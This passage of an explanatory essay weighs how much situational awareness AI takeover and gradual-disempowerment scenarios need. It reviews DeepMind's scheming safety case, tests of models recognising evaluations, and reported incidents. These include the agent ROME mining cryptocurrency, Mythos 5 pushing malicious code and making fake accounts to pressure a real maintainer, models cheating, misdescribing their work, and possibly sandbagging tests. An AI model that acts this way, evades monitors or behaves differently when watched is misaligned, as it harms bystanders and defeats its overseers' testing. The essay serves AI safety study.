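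An agent at the Chinese company Alibaba came closer to taking money. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that the agent, ROME, diverted processors to cryptocurrency mining during training and opened a connection to an outside computer, though none of its tasks required either. Alibaba's researchers learned about it from security alerts and at first suspected an ordinary intrusion or a configuration mistake. They attributed the behaviour to reinforcement learning, which had let the agent explore what its tools could do.

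Each of these agents used only what was in its immediate environment. Sakana's and OpenAI's agents tried to get more time or access to finish their tasks, which is instrumental convergence on a very small scale. ROME's mining is harder to interpret. Mining is useful to an agent that plans to spend the proceeds, but the researchers described no such plan, and ROME may have been repeating something common in its training data. None of the three cases shows an AI saving resources for later, which a trader has to do.

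### How long it would take to matter

Suppose an AI does learn to save, and starts with $1 million. To own $1.2 trillion, or roughly 1% of what the world currently produces in a year, it must multiply its money by 1.2 million. If it grows at a yearly rate *g*, the number of years it needs is

ln(1,200,000) ÷ ln(1 + *g*).

At 30% a year, that takes about 53 years, or about 20 if the AI doubles its money every year. The target would also grow with the world economy. If world output rose by 5% a year in money terms, the AI would need about 66 years at 30% growth, or 22 if it doubled its money yearly, to own the equivalent of 1% of output at the time.

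Annual growth of 30% is already a demanding assumption. Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, became famous for averaging about 20% over six decades, and at that rate the first calculation gives 77 years. The models in Vending-Bench grow their money much faster, but they start with $500, and a vending machine can sell only to people who walk past it. A trillion-dollar business has to find so many new customers that it affects everyone else's prices. A very capable AI might manage this by inventing products nobody else can make, though governments would be paying attention by then.

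An AI that needs decades to gather resources through trade must survive audits, competitors, new owners and its own replacement by a better model. The company that lent the coffee-parts agent its name could close the account at any time. An AI could shorten the wait by starting with more money, and people may provide it. Managing $10 billion for an investment fund would shorten the wait by about 35 years at 30% growth, although the money would belong to the fund's investors.

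### From wealth to power

A balance of $1.2 trillion would not give an AI control of the world. Several companies are already worth more than that, and courts still fine them. Spending money held in a bank also depends on other people carrying out the payment, and a government can order them not to, even when the money belongs to another state. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, although Russia had nuclear weapons and one of the world's largest armies.

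Luna told Sherwood News that it owned and operated its shop, but the founders of Andon Labs signed the lease and the company formally employs the staff (Shopifreaks, *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores*, 2026). In an interview quoted by Slashdot, one clerk described the job as "almost like I'm running the store". The clerk sometimes ignored Luna's instructions when following them would have left the sales floor unattended. Accounts differ on how much Luna decides. A founder spoke of shops with no human decision-makers, while the SFGate reporter wrote that people still had to approve everything. In either case, the company could replace Luna without its consent.

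In *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes how human investors could have wealth on paper but lose effective control over resources. The same distinction applies to AIs, because an AI's balance could rise every month while people kept the ability to take the money away.

*Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of power that an AI might get from money. The first, "resource control power", is the ability to allocate or withhold things that humanity values, including by directing what other people do. The second kind is being well placed to achieve one's own goal when circumstances change. If a bus to the airport breaks down, a passenger with money for a taxi has more of this second kind of power than one without, but she doesn't control anybody.

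They expect an AI with goals to want the second kind. Whether it would want the first depends on its goals and what else it can do. A mathematician, for example, may want only enough money to live on. An AI without a body might also prefer to keep people around as trading partners. An AI that trades may therefore reach a point where it has enough. That point is higher if the AI sees people as a threat to its survival, because then no ordinary balance makes its plans safe. Levinstein and Rushing estimate a 25% chance that an advanced AI would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

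Local knowledge starts to be insufficient when an AI has to protect a fortune from a state. The coffee-parts agent could learn from prices that rubber was scarce, but not that a court was about to freeze its account. A market price can reflect the risk that a government will seize a whole industry, if enough traders foresee it, but not a judge's opinion of one account holder. So the AI has to know which officials could act against it, what they could do and whether it could move its assets out of their reach.

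The AI could try to buy this knowledge. A company worried about a new law can hire a lobbyist without its managers ever learning how the legislature works, and many rich people have kept their money this way. If the AI did the same, the lobbyist would have the global awareness that the AI lacked. But the AI would still have to realise that it needed a lobbyist, choose a good one and notice if the advice was bad. A rich AI that knew nothing about politics would be as easy to mislead as the investors in Christiano's scenario. A lobbyist who discovered what the AI intended might also go to the police.

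### When trade stops being the best option

Yudkowsky argues that the AI would not go on respecting other people's property for long. He writes on Arbital that a strategy is useful for most goals only if it beats every alternative, not just doing nothing. A traveller can get to San Francisco by paying $20,000 for a ticket, but that's a bad idea if someone else sells one for $400. Similarly, an AI that wants paperclips would get more of them by trading with people than by sitting idle. But if it could get 10^55 paperclips by spreading as fast as possible and using all the matter it reached, and couldn't make that many through lawful trade, then obeying property rights is not its best strategy.

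The example starts with a superintelligence that nobody can oppose. An AI that the police can still switch off has different options, and lawful trade may be the best of them, as it is for most people who want to be rich. The argument therefore implies that trading AIs will stop trading fairly when they become strong enough for something else, such as theft, to work better. This would be a commercial version of Bostrom's treacherous turn.

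An AI can see that moment coming only if it can compare its income from trade with its chances of seizing what it wants, which takes the same broad knowledge as deciding to attempt a sudden takeover. A trader that knows only its own market can't make that comparison, but it can still notice smaller opportunities, such as a supplier that never checks its invoices. The September models did this when they kept or hid goods they had not paid for. Andon Labs also found that Fable 5 would lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when testers tried to make it. Andon Labs suggested that the model might avoid what people could most easily detect rather than what did the most harm, but warned against reading too much into one evaluation. If the suggestion is right, auditing invoices would do more to keep such a trader honest than laws it has never considered.

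### An economy that no longer needs people

Trade could also disempower humanity without any one AI becoming rich enough to matter. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described one such case, the "Production Web", in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). It begins when companies buy software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The software works so well that managers let it run their staff directly. Companies that automate more of their management close deals faster, so they outcompete the rest.

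Many of these companies then begin to trade mostly with each other. Some supply materials, others build factories or generate electricity, and together they can make almost anything without outside firms. They retire their workers with generous packages and replace them with software and robots. Each company roughly aims to produce as much as possible in its industry. People are better off for a time, but hardly any board members can follow what their company is doing. By the time people agree that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the factories and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and eventually the oxygen in the air.

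This resembles the loss of economic influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but here the systems' goals are badly wrong and people die. No company in the story plans to displace humanity. A cement producer's AI has to know about limestone, energy prices and its customers, and it learns about the rest of the web through prices. If steelmakers pay more for water than farmers can, the steelmakers get the water without their AI having to know that the farmers exist.

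A commenter on *What failure looks like* suggested that such an economy could end up under a single AI. Human companies become harder to coordinate as they grow, which limits how large they can usefully get. AIs might avoid this problem by merging their goals or copying themselves. Some governments might forbid such mergers, but others, wanting to compete, would allow them, and one AI could eventually run a whole country's economy and use it against everyone else. The AI would need global awareness for that last step, but it could have acquired most of the economy without it.

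Critch's version has no such AI, so something else must explain why governments can't close the factories. He describes the sites as well defended. An AI can order guards and fences against thieves as an ordinary business expense after reading an insurance quote. To prepare for soldiers with orders to take over a power station, the companies' AIs would need some idea of what an army is and why it might come. They wouldn't need that idea if a government defended the factories for them because its own army depended on what the factories made.

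## How much awareness current AI systems show

A current language model can explain what an army is and why one might seize a power station. The AIs that run the factories in Critch's story would also have to use that knowledge when deciding how to guard the site. Many tests of AI awareness check only whether a model can explain such things.

A test can measure what a system knows about the world, what it knows about its own situation, or whether it uses either kind of knowledge when it plans. Strategic awareness, as Carlsmith defines it, requires a system to use its knowledge in planning, so a quiz can't establish it. Researchers have to give the system a task and see whether its knowledge changes what it does. Failure on such a task is still hard to interpret, because a system that leaves its off switch alone may not know about the switch, or may know about it but have no goal that would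 lead it to interfere.

### The Situational Awareness Dataset

Researchers first measured situational awareness with quizzes. In 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, a set of questions for language models about themselves and their circumstances. It divides situational awareness into self-knowledge, inferences about the model's situation, and actions that fit those inferences. In one of its seven parts, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), models read short pieces of text and say whether each comes from a test or from real use. All 16 models in the original study did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, fell well short of people on some tasks.

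The scores have never been easy to interpret. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that the scores rise with those on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, so the dataset may partly measure general ability. A model might also have seen the questions during training. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) still uses the dataset as its main benchmark, but warns that apparent awareness of a test could be memory of its contents.

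### DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave models tasks instead of questions. They used the results to build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In it, they concluded that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

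The argument is that a misaligned AI would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause such harm because it lacked at least one of these. The logic is valid, and it is convenient for the developer, who only has to show that one ability is missing. But it works only if an AI needs both. If a model could do severe harm with stealth alone, proof that it lacked situational awareness would not rule out that harm.

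DeepMind tested models' situational awareness with eleven tasks, mostly carried out by an agent on a Linux computer with access to its own settings. In nine of them, the agent had to realise that it needed to change a configuration file to finish its work. In the others, it had to repair a broken tool or find information in logs. The models failed most of the tasks.

Five more tasks tested stealth. In one, the model had to find an opportunity for misconduct, carry it out and remove the traces. In another, it had to phrase forbidden content so that an automatic monitor would miss it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both. A task about sabotaging decisions gave DeepMind's argument less support, since models swayed people's choices 35 to 56% of the time without being caught.

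### What the external reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six specialists in safety engineering and AI that took about four person-months. The reviewers set out to show that the model was *not* safe to deploy, to counter the bias of a company assessing its own product. They had little contact with DeepMind, and they praised it for publishing an unusually explicit argument.

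The case omits much of what the reviewers needed. It covers "internal deployment" but doesn't specify whether that means within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and software on billions of devices. It also doesn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold for a single incident: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

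Barrett and colleagues then disputed the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had argued that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. Barrett and colleagues responded by citing two accidents in which nobody was hiding anything.

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code. In 45 minutes the firm sent more than four million orders into the stock market, and it lost over $460 million. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate put the cost at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In both cases, a single change passed through a privileged channel and the usual checks failed to stop it.

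Knight's loss was about half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so CrowdStrike is the better example. The reviewers also mention the French bank Société Générale, where a trader lost billions of euros in unauthorised trades. He concealed his positions, so the case suggests that moderate stealth can be enough, but not that an AI could do without stealth.

The accidents refute the general claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. They also show that something with no awareness, such as a faulty file, can be the immediate cause of a disaster. An AI with permission to change the same systems could cause similar losses without any plan, or with a plan that extended only to the next update.

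But neither accident came close to disempowering anyone permanently. Engineers repaired the computers, and Knight's trading partners carried on without it. Neither an AI nor deep dependence on the failed system stopped people from recovering. The accidents also involved no scheming. DeepMind's text was mostly about harm through scheming, although its headline claim was that the model could not cause severe harm at all.

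### How much situational awareness severe harm requires

DeepMind cited expert consensus for the other half of the premise, that severe harm needs at least basic situational awareness, but the reviewers read the sources and found no such consensus. Ajeya Cotra's 2022 report on how ordinary training could lead to AI takeover supports the idea that a model needs some situational awareness to scheme deliberately, but it sets no minimum. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* also describes failures that need none, such as a model that exploits flaws in its reward. Other papers that DeepMind cited mainly show that researchers can measure situational awareness and that it seems to grow with model size. The reviewers judged that the literature shows, at most, that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

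In one of the reviewers' own scenarios, an engineer gives a coding assistant broad permissions. The assistant changes settings that control how Google's cloud service handles traffic, a colleague approves the change because the automatic checks pass, and the next busy period brings down payment processors and airlines. The assistant needs to be able to write and modify code. Situational awareness would help but isn't necessary, because the engineer has already given it access. People can also supply knowledge, by pasting a network plan into a prompt or keeping notes that later copies of the model can read, so an AI doesn't always have to work out its situation for itself.

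These scenarios show that a developer can't rule out disasters by testing only for awareness. The harm they describe is on the scale of the CrowdStrike outage, so they aren't evidence that an AI could take over with so little knowledge.

### How strong DeepMind's evidence was

Even if the premise were right, the failed tasks may not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues considered the results moderate evidence that models did not reliably do what these tasks required, but only weak evidence that they lacked the awareness that would matter in real use.

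The reviewers count about three distinct tests among the eleven tasks, because nine depend on the same insight about a configuration file, and a model that misses it fails all nine. A model might also correctly identify that a setting is blocking it and still fail because it stops too early or uses its tools badly. Each task takes place in a single session, whereas an agent at work can learn about its surroundings over weeks.

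DeepMind also acknowledged that a model might fail on purpose, but the case offers no way to rule this out. The reviewers note that a model with even modest strategic awareness would have a motive to do badly on tests for it. There is no sign that Gemini 2.5 Pro did this, and its failures look much like the ordinary clumsiness of agents at the time. As models improve, it gets harder to attribute such failures to clumsiness.

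The case covered only immediate successors within about four months. It also relied on AI systems lacking abilities that companies are trying to build, since an agent is more useful when it knows its tools, permissions and limits. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, now in version 3.1, lists stealth and situational awareness together as a capability level that the company tracks.

### A wider survey of the evidence

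Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and situational awareness. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. The team rated six properties "weakly plausible", autonomous replication "speculative", and only situational awareness "weakly implausible".

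These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not probabilities. Three of the six studies on situational awareness found signs of it, but one of those was too flawed to provide much evidence. The other three found none, including DeepMind's, which received the highest rating of any study in the survey.

That is awkward, because Barrett and colleagues criticised the same study for covering too little, while Uuk and colleagues had rated its coverage "reasonable". If Uuk and colleagues had rated it "insufficient", their own rules would have reduced the whole study to "speculative". That would have left two usable studies on each side and made the rating for situational awareness "speculative" too. In the survey's own check, the rating for situational awareness also depends on the scoring, becoming "highly implausible" when the scoring is stricter and "weakly plausible" when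 it is more generous. None of the other seven properties switches between implausible and plausible in this check.

The survey was published in October 2026 but covers only models released up to mid-2025, and Uuk and colleagues warn that such assessments may always lag behind the newest systems.

### Recognising a test

Most newer evidence concerns one part of situational awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use. An early sign came in 2024, when Claude 3 Opus wrote that an odd sentence in a document might be there "to test if I was paying attention". Researchers have since measured this ability more carefully.

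Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify the tests. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model tested from each company outscored that company's older ones.

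Realistic tests can still be hard for models to spot. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether four models, including GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, could tell its staged coding sessions from real ones. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports that they did little better than chance. In a further comparison, however, two Claude models could, when asked, identify the tests that invited them to sabotage research. The situations that matter most for safety may therefore look the most artificial.

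Models' unprompted use of this ability has grown rapidly. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by AISI on 2 December, reviews the institute's recent tests of new models. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts.

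The 96% figure measures how often Mythos 5.2 suspected it was being tested. A model that suspected this in every conversation would score 100% even if it couldn't tell tests from real use at all. To know how well Mythos 5.2 can tell the difference, we would also need to know how often it suspects a test when it is working for a customer. Some models do say they are in a simulation when they aren't.

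Even so, a result like this makes other safety tests harder to trust. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model spoke so often about being tested.

### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

An AI can know that it is being tested without acting on that knowledge, and until recently this seems to have been common. In November 2026, the LessWrong writer peralice reported an experiment on two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable, using a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). In some runs, the instructions included an extra line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. For Fable 5.2, the rate fell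 from 34% to 7%.

The experiment told both models about the test, so it didn't measure whether they could recognise one. The models differed in how much they did with the information. peralice calls the results very tentative, after only a couple of days' work, and a model could also read the added line as a hint to behave well. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the other traps, but it still exploited a weakness in an ordinary coding benchmark and misdescribed some of its own solutions, so it had not simply become honest.

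Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside its models with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. Its researchers use them to judge whether awareness of a test is connected to a specific choice. They found this connection in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company doesn't report which way the choices went or how much they mattered.

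*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found misbehaviour in about 2 to 3% of simulated scenarios. Models that recognised the scenario as a test usually acted more safely, but recognition sometimes led them to misbehave. One possible explanation is that an agent has less reason to be careful if it believes nothing around it is real.

### A model that attacked real people

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, as was normal for these tests at the time. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software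 project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it.

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 often described the maintainer as a simulated character. If it sincerely believed this, it was planning from a mistaken view of the world, and better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by rerunning the incident in a sealed simulation. On tasks too long for its context window, a model works from a summary of its earlier progress. The investigators edited that summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise.

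After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the investigators let it continue its task, it attacked in every run, even with 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

So the model could work out the relevant fact but didn't base its plan on it. Five of the six other models in the comparison showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did. When models attacked, they had considered possible harm to real people in only 11 to 57% of runs, depending on the model. Opus 5.5 did not attack, though the investigators suspect this was partly because it realised more often that they might be testing its alignment.

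Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, finding excuses for what it was already doing. For example, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Alternatively, Anthropic's training may have taught it good judgement about questions, but less of this carried over to long, difficult tasks. The investigators could not decide between such explanations without knowing more about the training.

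Either way, the incident complicates the idea that an AI has a single level of awareness. Mythos 5 would have shown a good understanding of its situation in an interview, but while working it planned capably with a badly mistaken picture of who was real. Its behavior at work is the relevant evidence, because the awareness requirement of a threat model concerns the knowledge an AI uses in planning. The model's failure to use what it knew made it more dangerous in this case, so any comfort taken from its poor awareness while working would be misplaced.

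### Planning with a model of the world

None of these tests measures whether an AI considers states, armies or rival AIs when planning. DeepMind's tasks involve little beyond one computer. The eight properties in the survey by Uuk and colleagues include persuasion and self-preservation, but not an understanding of how a government would respond to either.

In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven European powers negotiate, form alliances and betray one another. In 40 online games against people, it ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. It had to model what each rival wanted and whom each would believe. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of eight fictional nations and found that all five models they tested tended to escalate conflicts, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons.

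But the rules of a game specify who matters and what moves are allowed. Cicero planned against France and Turkey as powers in a board game and, like AlphaGo, had no information about the people who could switch it off. The models in the war game could draw on broader knowledge, but the researchers had assigned their roles. Neither study shows a system using its knowledge of states to protect or extend its own power.

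To forecast elections and wars accurately, a model must know a great deal about the world, but it doesn't have to choose any action. Business simulations require a coherent plan over a simulated year, but they include nothing outside the market.

A better test would combine these elements without telling the agent about them. An agent might spend months building up a company in a simulated country where a regulator could shut it down. If the agent kept reserves abroad or built relationships with officials before anyone mentioned regulation, it would be planning for an institution that its task had not pointed out. Two of Anthropic's shop agents failed a small, accidental version of this test when they were ready to sign the onion contract. But they ran on models from 2025, and the difference between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 suggests that a model can start using what it knows within a single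 release. One problem with such a test is that the newest models might suspect the country was not real.

The AISI incident comes closest to providing such evidence outside a game. To get its code accepted, Mythos 5 had to consider how a maintainer decides what to approve and how apparent support from other users might influence that decision. This is planning at the level of a small organisation, although the AI had been asked only to solve a puzzle on a network. Its aim was still to finish the exercise, and the investigators describe no attempt to keep any power afterwards.

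### How far the premise is met

On the scale introduced at the start, the evidence looks like this:

| What the knowledge covers | Do current models have it? | Do they use it in their plans? |
|---|---|---|
| Task and score | Yes | Yes, sometimes to cheat |
| Immediate setting | Largely, though they can mistake real settings for tests | Increasingly, but unreliably |
| One organisation or market | Yes, in general terms | Sometimes |
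| The world | Yes, in general terms | In games; not shown for gaining or keeping power of their own |

Current models met the awareness premise some time ago if it only requires an AI to know what states, armies and data centres are. The newest models also largely meet it if an AI must know what it is and notice when people may be testing it, in which case the rating of "weakly implausible" no longer describes them well. They are less reliable at recognising when a situation is real.

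The premise in Carlsmith's full sense is still unproven. Recent models do act on what they know about their immediate setting, which is enough for some steps in gradual influence-seeking and for a good deal of damage. No published test discussed here has found a model that plans for lasting power while taking governments and rival AIs into account, but hardly any were designed to find one. Models already have most of the relevant facts, so to plan this way an AI would mainly need to start using what it knows when it plans, as Fable 5.2 apparently began to do with a single sentence about a benchmark.

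## Whether threat models that need less awareness are more likely soon

Current AI systems plan mainly with local knowledge, which is some reason to think that the threat models to worry about soon are those that need only local knowledge. AIs could meet this lower requirement earlier, and many more of them could meet it, including the pricing programs, coding agents and advisers that ordinary organisations run.

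Part of this argument rests on the rule that dropping a condition from a scenario never makes it less likely. A burglary by someone who knows the alarm code, for example, can't be more likely than a burglary by anyone at all. But this rule doesn't show that gradual disempowerment is more likely than sudden takeover, because gradual disempowerment has conditions of its own, some of which take years to come about.

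### How much difference one condition makes

Take a threat model that works only if an AI has global awareness. Let *a* be the probability that such an AI exists by a certain date, and *b* the probability that the rest of the story happens if it does. The whole story then has a probability of *a* × *b*. If it turns out that the AI doesn't need global awareness, and the rest of the story is just as likely without it, the probability rises to *b*. It has grown by a factor of

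*b* ÷ (*a* × *b*) = 1 ÷ *a*.

Dropping the awareness condition makes the threat model about 11% more likely if *a* is 0.9, and five times as likely if *a* is 0.2. The increase can be larger only if ignorance makes the other steps more likely. That can happen because ignorance can lead the AI to make reckless attempts, but most of those would fail.

The value of *a* should rise as AI improves, so dropping the condition makes the most difference in the near future. But *b* is probably small then too, because the AIs are less capable and people have put them in charge of less. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.01, dropping the condition raises the probability fivefold, from 0.2% to 1%, which is still far from likely.

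Carlsmith put numbers on a complete argument of this kind in 2021. Each probability below assumes that the statements above it are true.

| By 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AIs with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
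| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and collectively cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Some of this power-seeking, in aggregate, permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Strategic awareness is part of the first two rows, which have a combined probability of 52%. If both rows were certain, the total would rise to only about 10%. This increase overstates the effect of awareness, because the same rows also cover capability, planning and the incentives to build such systems.

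Carlsmith accepts that AIs without all three properties might seek power too, so the 5% is a lower bound on catastrophes from power-seeking. He allowed roughly another percentage point or two for all the power-seeking scenarios that don't fit his premises. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. None of these figures includes catastrophes without misaligned power-seeking, so they leave out most of the ways people could lose control without any AI planning it.

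### What takes the place of awareness

The comparison changes when the two threat models differ in more than one condition. These figures are invented and cover the same period for both.

| | AIs have the awareness it needs | Everything else happens, given that | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover that needs global awareness | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Gradual route that needs less | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |

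In this example, AIs are much more likely to meet the gradual route's awareness requirement, but sudden takeover is still more likely overall. The gradual route would be more likely if the chance of global awareness were below 0.475, or if the chance of everything else the gradual route needs were above about 0.063. Nobody can estimate these chances well enough to rule out either possibility. The example shows only that a lower awareness requirement doesn't determine which threat model is more likely.

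"Everything else" might well be less likely on the gradual route, because an AI that expects governments to resist can prepare for it. If no AI expects resistance, there must be another reason why governments fail to stop what is happening.

| Threat model | What does the work of an AI's foresight |
|---|---|
| Gradual influence-seeking | Many systems with a common flaw fail together, and people can't rebuild without them |
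| Getting what you measure; gradual disempowerment | Years of wide deployment, and competition that discourages correction |
| Accumulative collapse | Institutions lose resilience over many years, then a shock arrives |
| Ordinary trade | Decades of growth, protected by law or by governments that depend on the businesses |
| Takeover of one company first | A more capable successor that understands the world |
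| People use AI to seize power | The people's own plan |

The last two could happen quickly, but in both, someone or something still understands the wider world. The other four need time, very wide deployment, or both. So the threat models that most clearly don't need global awareness are also the hardest to complete soon.

They also have to explain why people would keep deploying AI for years while problems built up. In a sudden takeover, people have little chance to reconsider once the AI has acted. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh develops Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk and compares such a build-up to a financial crisis. Over several decades, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. As long as a bank that ran short could borrow from another, its difficulties didn't lead to stricter rules. Once reserves were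 low enough, a shock could spread through the whole system, although no bank had planned a crisis. If AI weakens institutions in this way, there may be no medium-sized accident to alarm people before a crisis.

Vredenburgh also explains why careful officials might never find the right moment to stop deploying AI. If each deployment adds a 0.001% chance of catastrophe, an official who looks at one hospital's scheduling system will reasonably approve it, because the benefits are large and the risk is negligible. But after 10,000 such approvals, the combined risk is nearly 10%.

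If AI progress stalled before any system could outwit everyone, people would be much safer from sudden takeover, but they could still make society fragile by connecting moderately capable systems to everything. Threat models that need less awareness matter most if AI improves slowly. The financial analogy gives less support to the claim that the damage would last, because central banks survived the 2008 crisis and now use stress tests to look for the next one. Vredenburgh suggests that societies need similar ways to measure their vulnerability to AI.

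### From a trillion dollars of damage to a permanent loss of control

Carlsmith's argument covers disaster in its fourth statement and disempowerment in its fifth. The threshold for disaster is a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, or a sixteenth of one estimate of what COVID-19 cost the United States.

The fourth statement adds up the damage from all the AIs, so no single AI has to cause much of it. Ten thousand AIs that each did $100 million of damage would reach $1 trillion. One might steal from its employer's customers, and another might disable a monitoring system and ruin a factory. Each would need to understand only the organisation it worked in. Carlsmith was writing about AIs with strategic awareness, but AIs with only local awareness could reach the same total.

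The fifth statement is also about the aggregate, so it doesn't require one AI to rule the world. But loss of control doesn't add up across separate failures the way damage does. If people repaired all ten thousand failures and removed the AIs responsible, they would still be in charge, though a trillion dollars poorer.

Uuk and colleagues describe how Stix and others (2025) classify losses of control by severity and persistence, meaning how hard the consequences are to stop. A "bounded" loss of control is severe but doesn't persist, while a "strict" one is both severe and persistent. Local awareness could be enough for a bounded loss of control. For a strict one, either the AI must understand how people would try to recover, or something else must prevent them from recovering.

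A costly failure could make the next step less likely. Carlsmith expects serious incidents to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led the United States and other countries to build fewer reactors. He gave the fifth statement 40%, so he thought people would more likely than not avoid permanent disempowerment even after strategically aware AIs had done a trillion dollars of damage. If the AIs responsible understood only their own workplaces, people should be even more likely to avoid it, unless they had come to depend on the AIs too much to remove them.

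Less capable AIs are also more likely to misbehave where people will catch them, so a period of narrowly aware AIs might give people useful warnings. Carlsmith doubts that warnings would be enough. Punishing an AI for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that developers can detect. More capable AIs would misbehave visibly less often, which could look like progress. Some developers would also carry on despite the warnings. With climate change, for example, scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus about it in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse when Carlsmith wrote.

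### Capable AIs in stories that don't require much awareness

A threat model that requires only local awareness may still assume AIs that know much more. Seven prominent takeover scenarios all feature highly agentic, generally capable systems. They are the classic takeover by one superintelligence, both halves of *What failure looks like*, Critch's Production Web and a faster version of it, Christiano's later story about AIs that make the world look good by controlling what people's sensors record, and Daniel Kokotajlo's story of a single project that slowly pulls ahead of the rest.

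Even the system that learns to suppress complaints about the police belongs to this group. It can do so without understanding the state, but an AI that could run a police department for years would almost certainly know what a government is. It would probably have gained that knowledge along with the skills it needed to be given the job. Carlsmith's 80% for strong incentives rests on a similar expectation, that agentic planning and strategic awareness will be necessary or very helpful for many of the tasks people want AI to do. He also allows that collections of specialised programs might do these tasks instead, in which case capable but narrow systems could become common.

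A low awareness requirement doesn't show that a threat model could happen with simpler AIs. A simpler system could perhaps replace the AI in the scenario, but only if people were willing to give it the same power. Kasirzadeh's accumulative collapse is the threat model that could most plausibly happen with simpler AIs, because much of its damage comes from criminals, fake videos and surveillance, none of which requires an AI that can run an institution.

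Experts have not clearly favoured either kind of story. In a survey published in 2021, leading AI safety and governance researchers estimated that the superintelligence story and the two halves of *What failure looks like* together covered about half of all existential catastrophes from AI. The survey came before companies had useful AI agents.

Later research has mostly studied AIs that act against their overseers. Uuk and colleagues found that agency was integral to every threat model they reviewed, but they had excluded "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over decisions until they can no longer oversee them effectively. The section on loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also focuses on the active kind, and its list of relevant capabilities includes agentic abilities and situational awareness. Most leading developers now test new models for such capabilities.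 These tests give little information about whether a hospital or a ministry could still manage without its AI, so a lack of evidence for passive loss of control is only weak evidence against it.

### How long AIs will remain narrow

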